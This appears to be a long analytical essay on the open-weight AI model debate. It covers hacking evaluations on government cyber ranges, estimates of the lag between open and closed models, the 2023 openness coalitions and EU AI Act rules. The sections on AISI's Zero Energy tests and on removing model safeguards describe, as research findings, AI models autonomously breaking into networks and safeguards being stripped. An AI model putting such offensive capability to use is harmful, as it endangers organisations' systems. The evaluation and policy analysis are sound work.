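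Simon Hedlin's case for open models in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) hardly depends on models being weak. He accepts that users can often strip out safeguards easily and that no developer can recall a downloaded model. But he argues that if the United States gave up on open models, Chinese ones would spread anyway, and some of them might be more dangerous. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also wants federal agencies to favour secure American open models for some of their work, and he wants closed developers to sell others the right to train on their models' outputs.

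This case for openness isn't quite unconditional either, because it places conditions on the model. It is weakest on the technology, since Hedlin hopes that American researchers will learn to remove dangerous abilities permanently, which nobody has yet managed for hacking.

The two writers in Breakthrough Journal think it unlikely that AI will act on its own motives, and they think the debate has focused far too much on extinction. They still hold that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". If they are right, LeCun's prediction that human-level intelligence is a long way off helps answer Hinton's fear of a hostile AI, but does much less to answer the fear that criminals will misuse capable AI tools.

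### What the best closed models could do by late 2026

The best public evidence on AI models' hacking ability comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

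AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the designers planted no route for an attacker to find. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login. Its goal was to obtain the research systems administrator's scrambled password, which an attacker can reuse.

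GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This went beyond repeating stored knowledge, although it happened in the one area where LeCun would expect it.

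The result has serious limits. The range had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, and AISI had turned off one important Windows defence for technical reasons. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be out of reach at the start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a "major step change" in the title of its post on the test. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

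AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so Zero Energy is a poor guide to what a criminal can do with Astra today, but a better guide to what he could do with an equally capable open model.

OpenAI had already announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High". The April 2025 version of its safety framework reserved that label for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. The label is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and it brings some prestige but also obliges the company to restrict what it sells. AISI has no model to sell, and its findings support the judgement for both Astra models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom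 „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian report on the test.

The evidence on biology depends much more on the companies' own claims. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A sceptic can fairly point to the second judgement, which fits LeCun's view that models invent little outside coding and mathematics. The first is harder for a sceptic to accept, though it concerns well-resourced groups and does not cover people acting alone. No outsider has published a laboratory test of a model this capable that would confirm or refute either judgement.

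So by the end of 2026, the doubt about capabilities looks weak for hacking and still defensible for biology.

### How far open models trail

These results come from closed models. Supporters of openness can say that open models haven't matched these results yet, so it matters how long they take to do so.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the best models of any kind. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

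The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on what "significantly better" means. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead at least 5 per cent of the time. When Epoch instead required a strictly higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six.

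Epoch gives two reasons why the real lag may be even longer than this. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers who run open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

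AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months at hacking. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, had a success rate similar to that of the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

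Other measurements disagree about where open models are further behind. NIST found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and about four months behind on hacking. In October, however, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability. If Barry counted from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. That would weaken Lambert's test, because a quiet month after the release of GLM-5.3 would show little about what a published Mythos would have done.

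A test by the evaluation company Vals in November points to a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED article, reports that a DeepSeek model anyone can download met 73 per cent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, against about 81 per cent for an OpenAI model available only to approved customers. In the harder break-in, DeepSeek's model scored 21 out of 31 and OpenAI's scored 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek's. To express the eight-point gap in months, we would need to know when an earlier closed model scored 73 per cent.

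### A level reached on 1 September 2026

If closed models reached a given level of hacking ability on 1 September 2026, the day of OpenAI's announcement about Astra, an open model would reach the same level on 1 January 2027 with a lag of four months, or on 1 April with a lag of seven. A lag of ten months, the longest that AISI measured in 2025, would give 1 July. All three dates fit a statement by British authorities, reported in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, that comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027.

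There are good reasons to doubt the calculation's assumption that the next lag will resemble the last few. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months by comparing open models with closed ones released up to February 2026. It warned that this result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A model can also match an older rival on short tasks and still fail at a long attack. GLM-5.2 used about as much computing as Claude Opus 4.6 to reach step 11 of The Last Ones, and then got stuck.

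Public access also depends on developers choosing to release their models. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, and Meta attached conditions to its openness. If the leading open developers withheld their strongest models, or a government made them do so, the public would wait longer for capabilities the developers already had. The lag could also shrink. It was shorter in AISI's 2026 tests than in its 2025 tests, and a developer that trains specifically for hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, might close it faster than general benchmarks suggest.

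Closed models usually reach a given capability before open ones, so governments can test them and learn roughly what open models will be able to do some months later. This is useful to people who hold the conditional version of the case. A supporter of openness who took the condition seriously could name a capability level in advance and agree to stop releasing models that reach it, but few have done so.

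### What survives if the doubt is wrong

The argument about power barely depends on doubt about near-term capabilities, and in one respect it is stronger without that doubt. Howard's warning already assumed extremely powerful AI, and the American government's block on foreign use of Fable and Mythos 5 would matter more if those models were more capable. But C(k) and M(k) would then rise together, so supporters who could once say that openness has almost no downside would have to argue that the downside is worth accepting.

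The reply about misuse holds only if there are also defences, namely fast patching against hackers, and DNA screening and public health against a pathogen. Recent work makes fast patching look harder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm, because an attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website.

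If the doubt about near-term capabilities proved wrong, Ng's preference for regulating applications would be weakened the most, because it would depend on somebody else controlling the physical steps needed to make a weapon. His charge that companies use science fiction to win favourable laws would also be much weaker, but his worry about who writes the laws would remain.

Hardly anyone seems willing to defend open release no matter how capable models become. That position would mean publishing a model that could reliably guide a novice in making a pandemic virus, on the ground that a monopoly would be worse. LeCun avoids the question by denying that such models are near or by trusting defenders to stay ahead. Hedlin would pay developers to remove the ability before release.

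### What happens if capabilities stall

People who fear catastrophic misuse also rely on a forecast. If models stopped improving at their late-2026 level, and that level was too low to enable such misuse, the argument about biology would lose its main premise. A licensing system would then impose burdens and give incumbents more power while preventing little harm.

Some of their proposals would hold up better than others if AI capabilities stalled. A harmless model would pass the tests that Amodei wants, and Bengio has already accepted the release of models too weak to cause a catastrophe. Hinton's Radio Shack comparison covered big models in general, so it would hold up poorly if they never became dangerous.

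A stall in capabilities would help the sceptics' case less on hacking, because closed models can already hack and open ones would only have to catch up. It would still give defenders time to work through existing flaws without facing a stronger attacker every few months. It would also ease LeCun's worry about concentration, at least in part, because free models would come to match the best closed ones, and the remaining difference would lie in safeguards, products and computing power.

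Both camps are tempted to apply evidence from one field to another. Sceptics cite novices' failures in the laboratory as if they showed that open models are harmless in general, and people worried about AI risks cite break-ins on simulated networks as if they showed that a pandemic is closer. AISI states in its July study that its hacking tests do not support inferences about other abilities.

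## The 2023 coalitions for openness: Mozilla's joint statement and the AI Alliance

The dispute over open models became a contest between organised groups in 2023. In May, scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Yann LeCun.

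The sentence did not propose a law, but others were suggesting licences for frontier models, as in the white paper that provoked Jeremy Howard's essay, and supporters of openness saw a connection. *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a post from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, said some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. The post links this charge to a report on Sam Altman's testimony to the US Congress that May.

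On 1 November the British government opened the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Mozilla disliked the summit's reliance on companies regulating themselves. It also disliked hints that governments might license large language models, which it thought would leave AI in fewer hands. Some of the campaigners who attended instead asked governments, in the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), to deal first with well-established harms, such as software that influences workers' pay or decides who gets social benefits. That is close to what Andrew Ng wants from regulators, although the harms they named have little to do with whether anyone publishes a model's weights.

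### What Mozilla's signatories claimed

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out on 31 October 2023, the day before the UK's AI Safety Summit. It is less than a page long and borrows the phrase "global priority" from the one-sentence May statement on extinction risk from AI, applying it to openness, transparency and broad access.

The joint statement's central claim is that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, which the signatories say they have seen "time and time again". They give no example, but Mozilla's post a week later said that open source had already helped people catch critical bugs in the tools used to develop AI. Those bugs were in ordinary software, so the example is good evidence for publishing code but provides little evidence about publishing weights.

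The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but reply that the same is true of proprietary technology. Mozilla's later post went further, claiming that internet history shows proprietary technologies are "just as likely to be abused". Even if that is right, it compares only how often people abuse a technology, not how much damage they do or whether anyone can stop them. The signatories never mention the main objection to their position, which is that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

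They then reject the idea that tight, proprietary control is the "only path" to protecting people from society-wide harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst". This is easy to agree with, because hardly anyone held that view. A month earlier, Seger and colleagues had argued for withholding some highly capable models, but they also wanted outside audits and public participation. Whether developers should withhold any models at all is a harder question, and people on either side of it could sign Mozilla's statement.

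The signatories warn that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition, but they don't describe the right kind. They ask for investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", to support independent research into AI's risks, help regulators monitor large AI systems, and make it easier for new developers to start. They don't propose a bill or a compute threshold, and they don't mention licensing.

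Mozilla's own November post was more specific than the joint statement. It asked governments to enforce competition law and noted that the United States still lacked a comprehensive privacy law. In March 2024 Mozilla joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and others in a letter to the US Commerce Department. They urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models, according to Mozilla (2024). Mozilla also softened its language within a week of the joint statement, which ends by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison". It then described open source as neither a silver bullet nor a danger.

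### Who signed, and why

By late 2023 more than 1,500 people had signed Mozilla's joint statement, and the published count later reached 1,821. The signatories acknowledge that they hold different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, and the people listed near the top do differ on this.

Some signatories had a commercial stake. LeCun and Joelle Pineau worked for Meta, which was giving Llama away. Three others came from Mistral, a French start-up that publishes models and was lobbying in Brussels at the time, and one came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. France's digital minister also signed. LeCun's own reasons were mostly about power. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

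Other signatories had spent years criticising companies like Meta. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji are known for exposing bias and other faults in commercial AI systems. For researchers like them, openness is mainly a way to hold developers to account. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, which publishes its data and code along with its models, also signed. So did Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her journalism, and Jimmy Wales of the Wikimedia Foundation, neither of whom was selling an AI model.

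At least two people signed both this statement and the one on extinction: Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The two positions are compatible, since someone can believe AI poses an extinction risk and still reject closed control as the only remedy. But Schneier's case shows that a signature can be a poor guide to the signer's views. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he didn't think AI threatened human extinction. He had read the May statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a risk to take seriously without panic. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements", but he signed Mozilla's five months later.

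### The AI Alliance

On 5 December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a coalition of organisations rather than individuals. *Champion for Openness*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, counted 57 founding members. They included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Oracle, Sony, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, CERN, NASA and many universities. They also included Howard's fast.ai and Emad Mostaque's Stability AI, although Mostaque had signed the statement on extinction.

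In its launch text, the AI Alliance set out six aims:

- benchmarks for responsible AI, and a catalogue of vetted safety tools
- open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones
- software that helps people use a wider range of AI chips
- training and research, especially in universities
- material to inform the public and lawmakers about risks and "precision regulation"
- projects and events that encourage open development

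"Precision regulation" is IBM's phrase for rules aimed at particular uses of AI, so the Alliance was leaning towards application-level regulation from the start. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and asked California to regulate applications instead of model development.

Most of the companies with the strongest models did not join the AI Alliance. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon among the absentees. The closed developers' absence is unsurprising, but some supporters of openness were also missing, including Mozilla and two publishers of popular open models, Mistral and EleutherAI.

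The members' commercial interests are easiest to see in the third aim. Nvidia dominates the AI chip market partly because so much AI software works best on its chips. AMD, Intel and the chip start-up Cerebras would gain if open software made it easier to switch away from Nvidia. Together AI sells computing for running open models, so it benefits when more people use them. ServiceNow, which sells business software, objected to a "winner-take-all approach", a natural worry for a company that might otherwise have to rent its AI from a rival. These interests don't make the members insincere, and NASA and the universities had no such products, but they explain why an alliance for openness would make chips one of its main concerns.

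### What "open" meant

Neither coalition defined "open". The signatories of Mozilla's statement thought the debate about the word's meaning "should not slow us down". Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice-president for AI research, told Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, that the Alliance had no view yet and would set up a working group to develop one. He mentioned a possible framework with several levels of openness.

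Lazzaro suspected that Meta was changing the ideals of open source instead of meeting them. Researchers had already called Meta's claim that Llama 2 was open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Start-ups could use Llama 2 freely, but its licence required the makers of very widely used products, including Meta's biggest rivals, to get special permission. Yet the Alliance listed Llama 2 first among its members' open models, alongside BLOOM, whose makers had documented its training data in detail. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said the Alliance would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not".

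This vagueness mattered because releasing only a model's weights creates most of the misuse risk but gives researchers only part of what they need. To trace a bias or check a developer's filtering, they also need the training data. Campaigners who cite the benefits of open science to defend a weights-only release therefore overstate what it offers.

Mozilla tried to resolve this at the Columbia Convening, a meeting it held with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics in New York on 29 February 2024. More than 40 people took part, including Anthony Annunziata, who led IBM's work on the Alliance. Basdevant wrote up the results with colleagues including LeCun, Nathan Lambert, Sayash Kapoor, Mozilla's president Mark Surman and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative.

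They divided a model into datasets, code and weights, each with smaller parts that a developer can publish or withhold. The rest of the system includes the chips the model runs on, the interface and the filters. Documentation, safeguards and licences can apply to any of these parts. Asking whether a model is open therefore means asking which parts are open, to whom and on what terms.

The paper deliberately leaves out a list of requirements for calling a system open. Such a list would have forced Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, and the head of the Open Source Initiative to agree on whether Llama qualified, so leaving it out probably made the paper possible. LeCun and his co-authors also admitted that openness doesn't necessarily stop a few rich laboratories from having most of the influence.

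A second convening in November 2024, co-sponsored by the French government's AI Action Summit, discussed how to make open systems safe, a question the 2023 statement had treated as largely settled. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, participants worked from the premise that no model is safe or aligned for every purpose. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), appeared the following June. By November 2025, Mozilla was writing to European governments mainly about independence. Its *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025) still describes open source as the key to independent audits, but presents it first as a way to strengthen European technology and protect European languages.

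### Project Tapestry

The Alliance moved in the same direction. It now has more than 200 member organisations, and in 2026 it launched Project Tapestry, an attempt to train a shared open model. LeCun, who has left Meta and is the Alliance's chief science adviser, promoted the project at the United Nations. In Belshaw's transcript of the speech, LeCun recalls trying to persuade Meta's leaders to take a major role in such a project, but says this "didn't quite fly".

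Tapestry's partners keep their training data on site and exchange only weights. Each site starts with the same model, trains it on its own texts, and sends back the altered weights, which the partners combine into a new shared version. In a made-up example, suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.60 on Hindi texts in India and to 0.44 on Vietnamese texts in Hanoi. In the simplest version of the method, the partners average the two, and both sites continue from 0.52. LeCun wants the partners to exchange weights as often as possible because the copies diverge between exchanges.

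About 30 researchers and technical leaders planned the work in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026). LeCun lists participants from several EU countries, India, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, among others. Nvidia, absent in 2023, also attended. The AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* describes a first trial in which four sites, including India's BharatGen and Monash University in Australia, trained and tuned shared models without moving any data. The Alliance calls it "a first result, not a finished answer". The trial shows that the exchange can work, but provides little evidence about whether such a network could match a company training on one very large cluster.

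Two difficulties will remain even if the training works. Models memorise some of their training data, so keeping data at home doesn't guarantee privacy. Lazzaro's newsletter on the Alliance's launch describes how researchers extracted more than 10,000 training examples word for word from an OpenAI model with $200 worth of queries. The second difficulty is that outsiders can't inspect private data. If the finished model treated an ethnic minority unfairly, the partners might publish the weights and still be unable to show anyone the texts responsible. Countries have good reasons to want control of their data, but that control limits how far Tapestry can be open science.

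The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) addresses a weakness in the Alliance's original case. It acknowledges that "open weights alone do not make pretraining participatory", and that most of the world downloads the result while "almost no one shapes the process". Critics could have made the same point about Llama in 2023. But the project may still begin from someone else's choices. According to its technical site, one group's tasks include selecting an existing open-weight model as a starting point.

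### What the coalitions changed

The coalitions' effect on governments is hard to isolate. President Biden's order to study open weights came out the day before Mozilla's statement, so the statement can't have caused it. In July 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being, much as Mozilla and its allies had asked in March. Mozilla, Meta, Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy and Technology had all drawn on the Columbia Convening in their submissions. But the studies available in early 2024 gave the NTIA little reason to restrict anything, so it might well have reached the same conclusion without those submissions.

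The coalitions had a clearer effect on the argument itself. In October 2023 a politician could easily have thought that AI experts agreed on the need for tight control. After Mozilla's statement, anyone claiming this had to ignore well over a thousand signatories, including a Turing Award winner. An interview published by OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain, says that after the Bletchley summit people went from being terrified of open-source AI to seeing its opportunities, though OpenUK would welcome such a change. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* also defends open source as safe partly by citing how many people signed Mozilla's statement, but that number is not evidence that they are right.

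By 2026 Chinese companies were publishing most of the leading open models, and neither coalition had much influence over how those companies tested their models or what they released. The Alliance's founding list includes institutions from Singapore, Japan, India, Israel and Switzerland, but none from mainland China.

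## The dispute over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

In late 2023, while Mozilla was gathering signatures and the AI Alliance was gathering members, European governments were arguing over the same question in the nearly finished AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of language models. Its draft was close to what Andrew Ng would later ask for.

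### A draft about uses

The Commission's proposal sorted uses of AI by how much harm they could do. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the proposal would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, assisting in surgery or checking travel documents, would have to meet requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The proposal would leave alone the vast majority of AI, including spam filters and video games.

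This scheme assumes that a product has a specific purpose, such as ranking job applicants. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, has no single purpose, because the same model can write a birthday poem, rank applicants or advise a patient. Under the 2021 draft, a company that built a hiring tool on such a model would have had to meet all the duties itself, even though it hadn't trained the model and couldn't inspect it.

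The European Parliament responded in June 2023 with a version that put duties on the developers of "foundation models", then the name for large models that can support many products. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes it as the only draft with detailed rules for these models. The Council, which represents the national governments, had settled its position in December 2022, too early to take account of ChatGPT. The two institutions then had to agree on one text.

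### The revolt of November 2023

The talks were going fairly well until 9 November 2023, when government officials opposed any regulation of foundation models at a Council working group. Tech Policy Press reports that Germany, France and Italy had abruptly reversed their position under pressure from national AI companies, and that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances of passing at 0 or 10 per cent.

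In a joint paper later that month, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to publish model cards, which describe a model and its limits, but there would be no penalties at first (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). The governments opposed "untested norms" and argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems, not in the technology (Digital Watch, *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). For example, the ChatGPT app would be covered, but GPT-4, the model behind it, would not (Fortune, 2023).

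This is almost word for word Ng's distinction between technology and applications, but the governments also had companies to protect. Germany was backing Aleph Alpha, a start-up with money from SAP and Bosch. France had Mistral, where Cédric O, a co-founder and former digital minister, led the lobbying. Both governments argued openly that the rules would hurt home-grown companies. Mistral wanted the law to regulate applications rather than model makers, though it denied lobbying to block the Act.

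In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng wrote that France and Germany had objected to the draft "with good reason", because it imposed onerous reporting on developers, including those who meant to release their work openly. He thought that Europeans worried too much about extinction, and that countries behind the United States would find it harder to catch up if regulation raised the barriers to open source. He also wrote that Yann LeCun shared his distinction between technology and applications.

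Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and other open-source organisations had made a milder request in July 2023. They wanted developers to be able to share components in public repositories without taking on the duties of someone selling a product. They also wanted the requirements for foundation models to be proportionate, but didn't ask lawmakers to leave those models out of the Act.

Critics of the joint paper thought self-regulation would achieve very little. A code with no outside check and no sanction requires little more from a developer than a statement of principles. AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November, and Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed large companies for the deadlock. Parliament also rejected the paper, but Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) pointed out that three of the EU's largest countries could probably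 deny the Council the majority it needed. Negotiators were still stuck on 27 November. The Spanish government, then chairing the Council, had proposed a compromise with stricter rules for only the most powerful models. The deal of 9 December roughly followed that pattern.

### Why lawmakers kept the model rules

The case for regulating models in the Act has less to do with extinction than Ng's letter suggests. One reason to regulate them, which the Commission gives in its guidance to developers, is that companies building on a model need information that only its developer has. For example, a firm that sells pharmacies a chatbot built on someone else's model can test the answers, but it can't know which medical texts the developer used or left out unless the developer tells it. Ng's scheme doesn't require the developer to share that information.

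Copyright is another reason. If a developer trains on novels without permission, any infringement happens before there is an application, so rules about applications come too late to deal with it.

Only the third reason concerns the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models of their time. The European Commission noted in 2025 that a handful of companies were making such models and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. The heaviest duties therefore fall on companies that can afford them, which partly answers the worry about small developers, at least while training stays that expensive.

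The sceptics' best reply is that lawmakers had to choose a measure of danger and chose the amount of computing used in training. Ng compares this to regulating motors by horsepower. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but prefers it because a developer can estimate it fairly easily. That is a reasonable defence of using compute as a first filter but not as the only test, which is why the Act also lets the Commission designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

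### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Exceptions include models that only transcribe speech, however much computing went into them. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

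Developers of all such models have four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the Act's current text:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

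A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission reasons that an open release already provides much of the transparency the documentation is meant to provide. But it doesn't reveal the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory. The exemption is therefore easier to get than the Open Source Initiative's label, which requires detailed information about the data.

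The licence conditions are stricter than what many people mean by "open". A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 2 licence had such a user limit. A model is also disqualified if its developer charges for access or hosts it only on a site that shows advertisements. Putting a model in an open repository doesn't count as making money from it, which gave the open-source organisations part of what they had asked for. The duties fall on the developer who uploads the model, not on the site that stores it.

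A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion, and the European Commission can change this number as technology improves, according to its *Article 51* page. Developers of models above the threshold must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. According to Recital 104, a passage explaining the law's purpose which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt such a model.

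Supporters of openness say it both replaces paperwork and makes a powerful model safe, but the lawmakers accepted only the first claim.

### Two open-weight developers

OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model probably falls below the line. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of that speed, the total was

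2.1 million × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations,

or less than a third of the threshold. The Commission also counts computing spent on things like generating artificial training data, so the true figure may be higher. If it is still below 10^25, and the Commission hasn't designated the model, OpenAI needs only a copyright policy and a training summary for gpt-oss, because the Apache 2.0 licence meets the conditions.

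Now suppose a French company uses ten times as many chip hours, or about 3 × 10^25 operations, and publishes its model under the same licence. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, give the authorities and its customers the documentation from which OpenAI is exempt, and carry out the tests and the risk reduction. The Act doesn't forbid it to publish the weights.

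Some of these duties make much more sense for a closed model. The French company can protect its weights from thieves until release day, but there is no point once they are public. It must report serious incidents but can't see what people do with their copies of the model. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties, allows for this. *Beyond the Binary* explains that under the Code, open developers should concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

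The Commission's strongest power, requiring a developer to withdraw a model from the market, has the same limit. It would cut off a closed model's customers but not people who had already downloaded an open one. So the Act can have the most effect on an open model before publication, when the developer tests it.

### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible

People often fine-tune open models, but the Act doesn't specify when this makes them the new provider, with a provider's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidance, they become the provider only if their change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

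A third of the compute used to train gpt-oss is about 700,000 chip hours. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the test becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model below the systemic-risk line, that is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 23,000 chip hours at the same speed. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records would fall below either figure. The Commission admits that few modifications would count at present and says the rule is meant for the future.

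But, as Gomes objected, stripping out a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than that. Under the guidance, however, the one-third threshold is only an indication, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could argue that stripping the safeguards from a very capable model is such a change, and then pursue a company that sold the stripped version. It would find it much harder to pursue the lone attacker, because the definition of a provider depends on supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, and the Act doesn't cover non-professional use.

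The guidance also excuses the original developer from foreseeing the risks of very large modifications. This implies that the developer of a model with systemic risk should foresee the risks of small ones, including the cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. If the Commission reads the guidance that way, worst-case testing like OpenAI's on gpt-oss would be close to a legal requirement for the largest open models in Europe.

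### How developers responded

Independent experts finished the Code of Practice in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Mistral signed even though two years earlier it had wanted the law to leave model makers out. The three governments had also proposed a code in 2023, but this one accompanies legal duties backed by fines.

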